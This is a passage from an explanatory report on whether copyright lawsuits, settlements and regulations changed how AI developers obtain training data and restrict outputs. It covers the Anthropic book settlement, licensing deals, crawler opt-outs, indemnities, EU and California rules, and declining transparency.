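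Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Only 350 owners validly opted out in time, removing 1,802 works from the settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own suits. Those suits may delay the destruction of the files, because the agreement lets Anthropic keep any files it must preserve by law or court order.

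The judge also cut the class lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware quotes a calculation that this leaves roughly $3,127 for each claimed work. An author whose publishing contract is still in force normally splits the money equally with the publisher. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half could be worth about $21 million. Several appeals were filed in August. Two came from law firms and concerned fees, while a third, from a class member, also challenged the exclusion of unregistered books. In November the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of November 23, 2026.

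The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* concludes that downloading books from pirate sites on an industrial scale "carries a hefty price tag". The settlement cost far more than second-hand copies of the books would have, but it is less clear whether it deters piracy. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors in the month it filed the settlement. A developer with similar funding might accept such a cost if it expected pirated books to give it a decisive lead, though one with less money might not survive it.

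### Licences with news, book and music companies

Some developers were buying licences before copyright owners began suing them. Shutterstock, a stock image company, has supplied OpenAI with training images since 2021. OpenAI reached its first large news deals, with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, in July and December 2023. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* names more than 20 publications that had partnered with the company by 2024, including *The Atlantic* and titles owned by Condé Nast, News Corp and Vox Media.

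OpenAI also says it was negotiating with the *Times* when the paper sued. If so, a failed negotiation helped cause the suit. This makes the order of suits and licences hard to interpret. When many licences follow many suits, litigation may have frightened developers into paying, or both sides may have been bargaining all along and the publishers who disliked the offers went to court. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks the news publishers that have sued and those that have signed licences. In November it added suits by American newspapers against Brave Software and by Canadian publishers against Anthropic.

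The deals often cover more than training. OpenAI says its news partnerships help publishers reach new audiences and build products. A chatbot needs current articles to answer questions about the day's news, and a developer might pay for reliable access to them even if training were certain to be fair use.

Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* suggests that the publisher's licence Alsup mentioned may have been a deal signed by HarperCollins or Wiley. HarperCollins reportedly offered $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. That is more than Anthropic's settlement paid for each book it had pirated, but the licence also allowed future use, which the settlement did not.

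Music provides the clearest case of a lawsuit changing a product. In June 2024, labels belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno, which makes a song generator. Warner settled in November 2025, and Suno launched its v6 models on September 9, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno developed them with Warner and two other music companies, BMG and Believe, and will retire all its earlier models, as the Warner settlement requires. This requirement is stronger evidence of the lawsuit's effect than the new models are, because Suno might have trained on licensed recordings to get better data.

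Suno licensed the catalogue of the company that settled. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, says the new models contain no data from Universal or Sony, the two that had not settled, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). But Suno also used data on its users' preferences. Much of that data probably records how people reacted to songs from the earlier models, so the disputed training may still contribute to v6. BMG and Believe had not joined the labels' suit, so a copyright owner evidently did not have to sue Suno to get a deal, though the suit may have strengthened the two companies' bargaining position.

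### Crawler opt-outs

Developers also began to let website owners keep their content out of training data. OpenAI published instructions for blocking its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, and Google introduced a similar control the following month. The owner adds a line to a text file called robots.txt, and the company promises to respect it.

An opt-out places little burden on the developer and might help it show good faith in court. It helps website owners much more than authors. A novelist cannot edit the robots.txt file of a site that has posted a pirated copy of her book. Blocking a crawler today also does not remove what the developer collected last year. An opt-out would not have affected Anthropic's downloads from LibGen, which did not depend on crawling the authors' own websites.

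### What companies say they block

OpenAI says its models "have safeguards to avoid replicating the material they learn from", but does not explain how the safeguards work. Anthropic ran software that screened users' prompts and Claude's answers, according to the *Bartz* record. Google's documentation for developers lists recitation of training text among the reasons Gemini may stop an answer. Microsoft offers its cloud customers detectors for protected text and code. Meta relies more on training Llama not to repeat its sources, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a filter.

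These statements are evidence that safeguards exist, but not of how often they fail, and the independent tests described earlier gave very uneven results. The statements also seldom include a starting date or a measurement from before the safeguard, so nobody can use them to tell whether a lawsuit improved anything. In 2025 Anthropic agreed with the music publishers to keep its existing lyric guardrails, which may have stopped it from weakening them but added no new precaution.

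A settlement with Universal in October 2025 led another song generator, Udio, to stop people from downloading the songs they made and to announce that its future licensed service would keep songs inside the platform. Unlike a filter, this restriction prevents even songs that copy nothing from competing with human recordings on streaming services. Universal therefore obtained by contract some protection against market dilution, which no appeals court has yet recognised as a harm in an AI case. ArtistDirect reports that Suno's v6 adds watermarks and audio fingerprints. These can help trace or identify a song, but they do not by themselves stop anyone from making or selling it.

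OpenAI has also restricted outputs without a court order. It designed its image generator DALL·E 3, released in 2023, to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, although copyright does not protect style. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app on September 30, 2025, copyright owners had to object if they didn't want users to generate their characters. Owners complained, and within days the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them more control, closer to a system of prior permission. Fear of a suit could explain this reversal, but so could embarrassment or a wish to do business with film studios.

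### Indemnities for business customers

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. In 2023 several developers promised to indemnify businesses that were sued for copyright infringement over AI output:

| Company | Announced | Main limits at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September | Commercial customers who used the built-in filters and did not try to infringe |
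| Google | October | Named business products, and no cover for intentional infringement |
| OpenAI | November | ChatGPT Enterprise and the service for software developers, but not ordinary ChatGPT accounts |
| Anthropic | December | Commercial customers using the service as its terms allowed |

The conditions affect what customers do. A bank that turns off Microsoft's filter to get fewer refusals may lose its protection, so it has a reason to leave the filter on. Microsoft later set more detailed requirements for companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models through its cloud service. These companies had to adopt specified safeguards and keep their test results. The arrangement works like a private safe harbour in which the developer, rather than Congress, sets the standard of care.

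Indemnities also weaken the effect of *Cox*. That decision may protect a developer from contributory liability when a customer uses its model to infringe, but a developer that has agreed to pay the customer's damages still has a financial reason to prevent infringement. Developers generally do not indemnify consumers. Their terms of use instead forbid consumers to infringe, which does little to help someone who cannot tell that a chatbot's answer came from a novel.

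Meta took nearly the opposite approach with Llama, whose licence makes users indemnify Meta against claims that arise from their use of the model. Users who sue Meta for infringement over Llama also lose their right to use it. Meta charges nothing for the weights and cannot control what people do with them, so it has less revenue to cover such claims and fewer ways to prevent them.

Microsoft said it was responding to customers who worried about infringement claims. Those customers wanted protection because they could be sued, so in meeting their demand Microsoft was also responding to the threat of liability.

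### Duties in Europe and California

Regulation has given developers a separate reason to take care. Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply new general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. Companies have until August 2, 2027, to meet these requirements for models that were already on the market. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine model providers from August 2, 2026.

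The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that helps companies show they are complying. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit themselves to:

- avoid bypassing paywalls and other access controls when crawling, and leave out websites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers;
- respect robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable opt-outs;
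- use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing outputs, and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
- give copyright owners a contact point and a way to complain.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign still have to meet the duties in the Act, but must find another way to show that they comply.

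California's training-data law took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers that offer generative AI to Californians must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law does not require a list of titles, so a novelist may learn that a developer trained on copyrighted books without finding out whether hers was among them. The summaries are therefore unlikely to replace the evidence disclosed in a lawsuit.

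### The order of events

A lawsuit cannot have caused a change that came before it. Putting the main events in order rules out some explanations:

| Date | Lawsuits, rulings and laws | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | | OpenAI licenses images; Anthropic downloads pirated books |
| 2023 | Artists, authors, music publishers and the *Times* sue | OpenAI signs news deals; companies offer opt-outs and indemnities |
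| February 2024 | | Anthropic hires Turvey to obtain books |
| June–August 2024 | Labels sue Suno; authors sue Anthropic | |
| June 2025 | *Bartz* and *Kadrey* find training fair | |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin | Anthropic agrees to settle |
| October–November 2025 | | Udio settles with Universal and Warner; Suno settles with Warner |
| January 2026 | California's disclosure law takes effect | |
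| March 2026 | *Cox* narrows contributory liability | |
| September 2026 | *Ross* rejects fair use | Suno launches licensed models |

Most of the voluntary changes began in 2023 and 2024, before any court had ruled on training a generative model. Licensing continued after favourable rulings. Suno signed with Warner five months after two judges called training on books highly transformative. Suno may have thought those rulings would not help it much, because music was a riskier case than books. A song generator's output can serve the same listeners as the recordings it was trained on.

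EU regulation was probably not the original cause of the opt-outs and indemnities, since the duties took effect two years later. It is still possible, because lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act throughout 2023 and companies often prepare for rules they expect.

### Why case reports cannot settle the question

Court records cover only developers that were sued, and they are most complete for disputes that went far enough to produce evidence. They don't include companies that decided not to use shadow libraries or companies that used pirated books and were never caught. Because the cases are not a random sample, they cannot show how common either kind of conduct is or how much liability changed it.

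A better test would compare developers that were sued with similar ones that were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers could extract long passages from 10% of sampled books before a lawsuit and 4% afterwards, while the rate at developers nobody had sued fell from 9% to 5% over the same period. The estimated effect of being sued would be two percentage points, the difference between the six-point and four-point declines. The other four points might have happened anyway, perhaps because all developers had learned to remove duplicates from training data.

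Even this comparison would probably understate the effect of liability, because a suit against OpenAI also frightens competitors that haven't been sued. But copyright owners choose whom to sue. If they pick the companies whose models copy most, those companies have the most room to improve, which could make the suits look more effective than they were. Comparing Meta with the companies that signed the EU code raises a similar problem, because it would mix the effect of signing with the many other differences between them.

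Comparisons within a single company avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic wanted the same kinds of books before and after it grew uneasy about piracy, but it changed where it got them. Suno wanted popular recordings from every label but says it used only those it had licensed. In both cases, demand for good data stayed roughly constant while the legal position varied. Two companies are too few to estimate an average effect, but these cases make it unlikely that liability had no effect.

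The evidence is thinner for output filters. No company has published dated figures on how much protected text its products released before and after a suit. A filter can also protect a company's reputation, satisfy business customers and help it comply with the EU code, so the filter's existence is weak evidence of why the company added it.

New lawsuits are also a poor measure of deterrence, because they often concern copying from years earlier and because a large settlement encourages other owners to sue. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits in that month, but these do not show that deterrence failed.

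### Less disclosure and more stored conversations

Liability can also make developers more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their most important models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Both findings are consistent with companies fearing that disclosure would give copyright owners evidence against them.

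The fall is weaker evidence of copyright's influence than it looks. The 2025 edition added new questions and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Companies were also very secretive about the computing power they used for training, which would be of little help to a copyright plaintiff. The desire to keep secrets from competitors explains this secrecy at least as well as copyright does. The 2024 edition had reported that transparency was improving, although many of the major suits had already begun.

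The *Bartz* record contains more direct evidence of secrecy. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing which data it had used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025 and contested their right to it. It also told the court that it could not practically count all its training copies. Alsup held the gaps against Anthropic because it had the burden of proving fair use. That approach gives developers less reason to withhold records once a suit has begun, but it does not affect a developer that avoids a suit by never disclosing what it copied.

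Litigation has also affected people who have no stake in the copyright dispute. According to OpenAI, the *Times* sought 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations to look for infringing outputs and later obtained access to 20 million. The company says it removed identifying details first. It also says the newspaper had earlier asked the court to make OpenAI keep all users' chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the *Times* as a threat to privacy, but users' privacy does conflict with the need for evidence. Conversation logs are the best evidence of whether ordinary users receive copied articles, and using them requires keeping and searching what millions of people typed.
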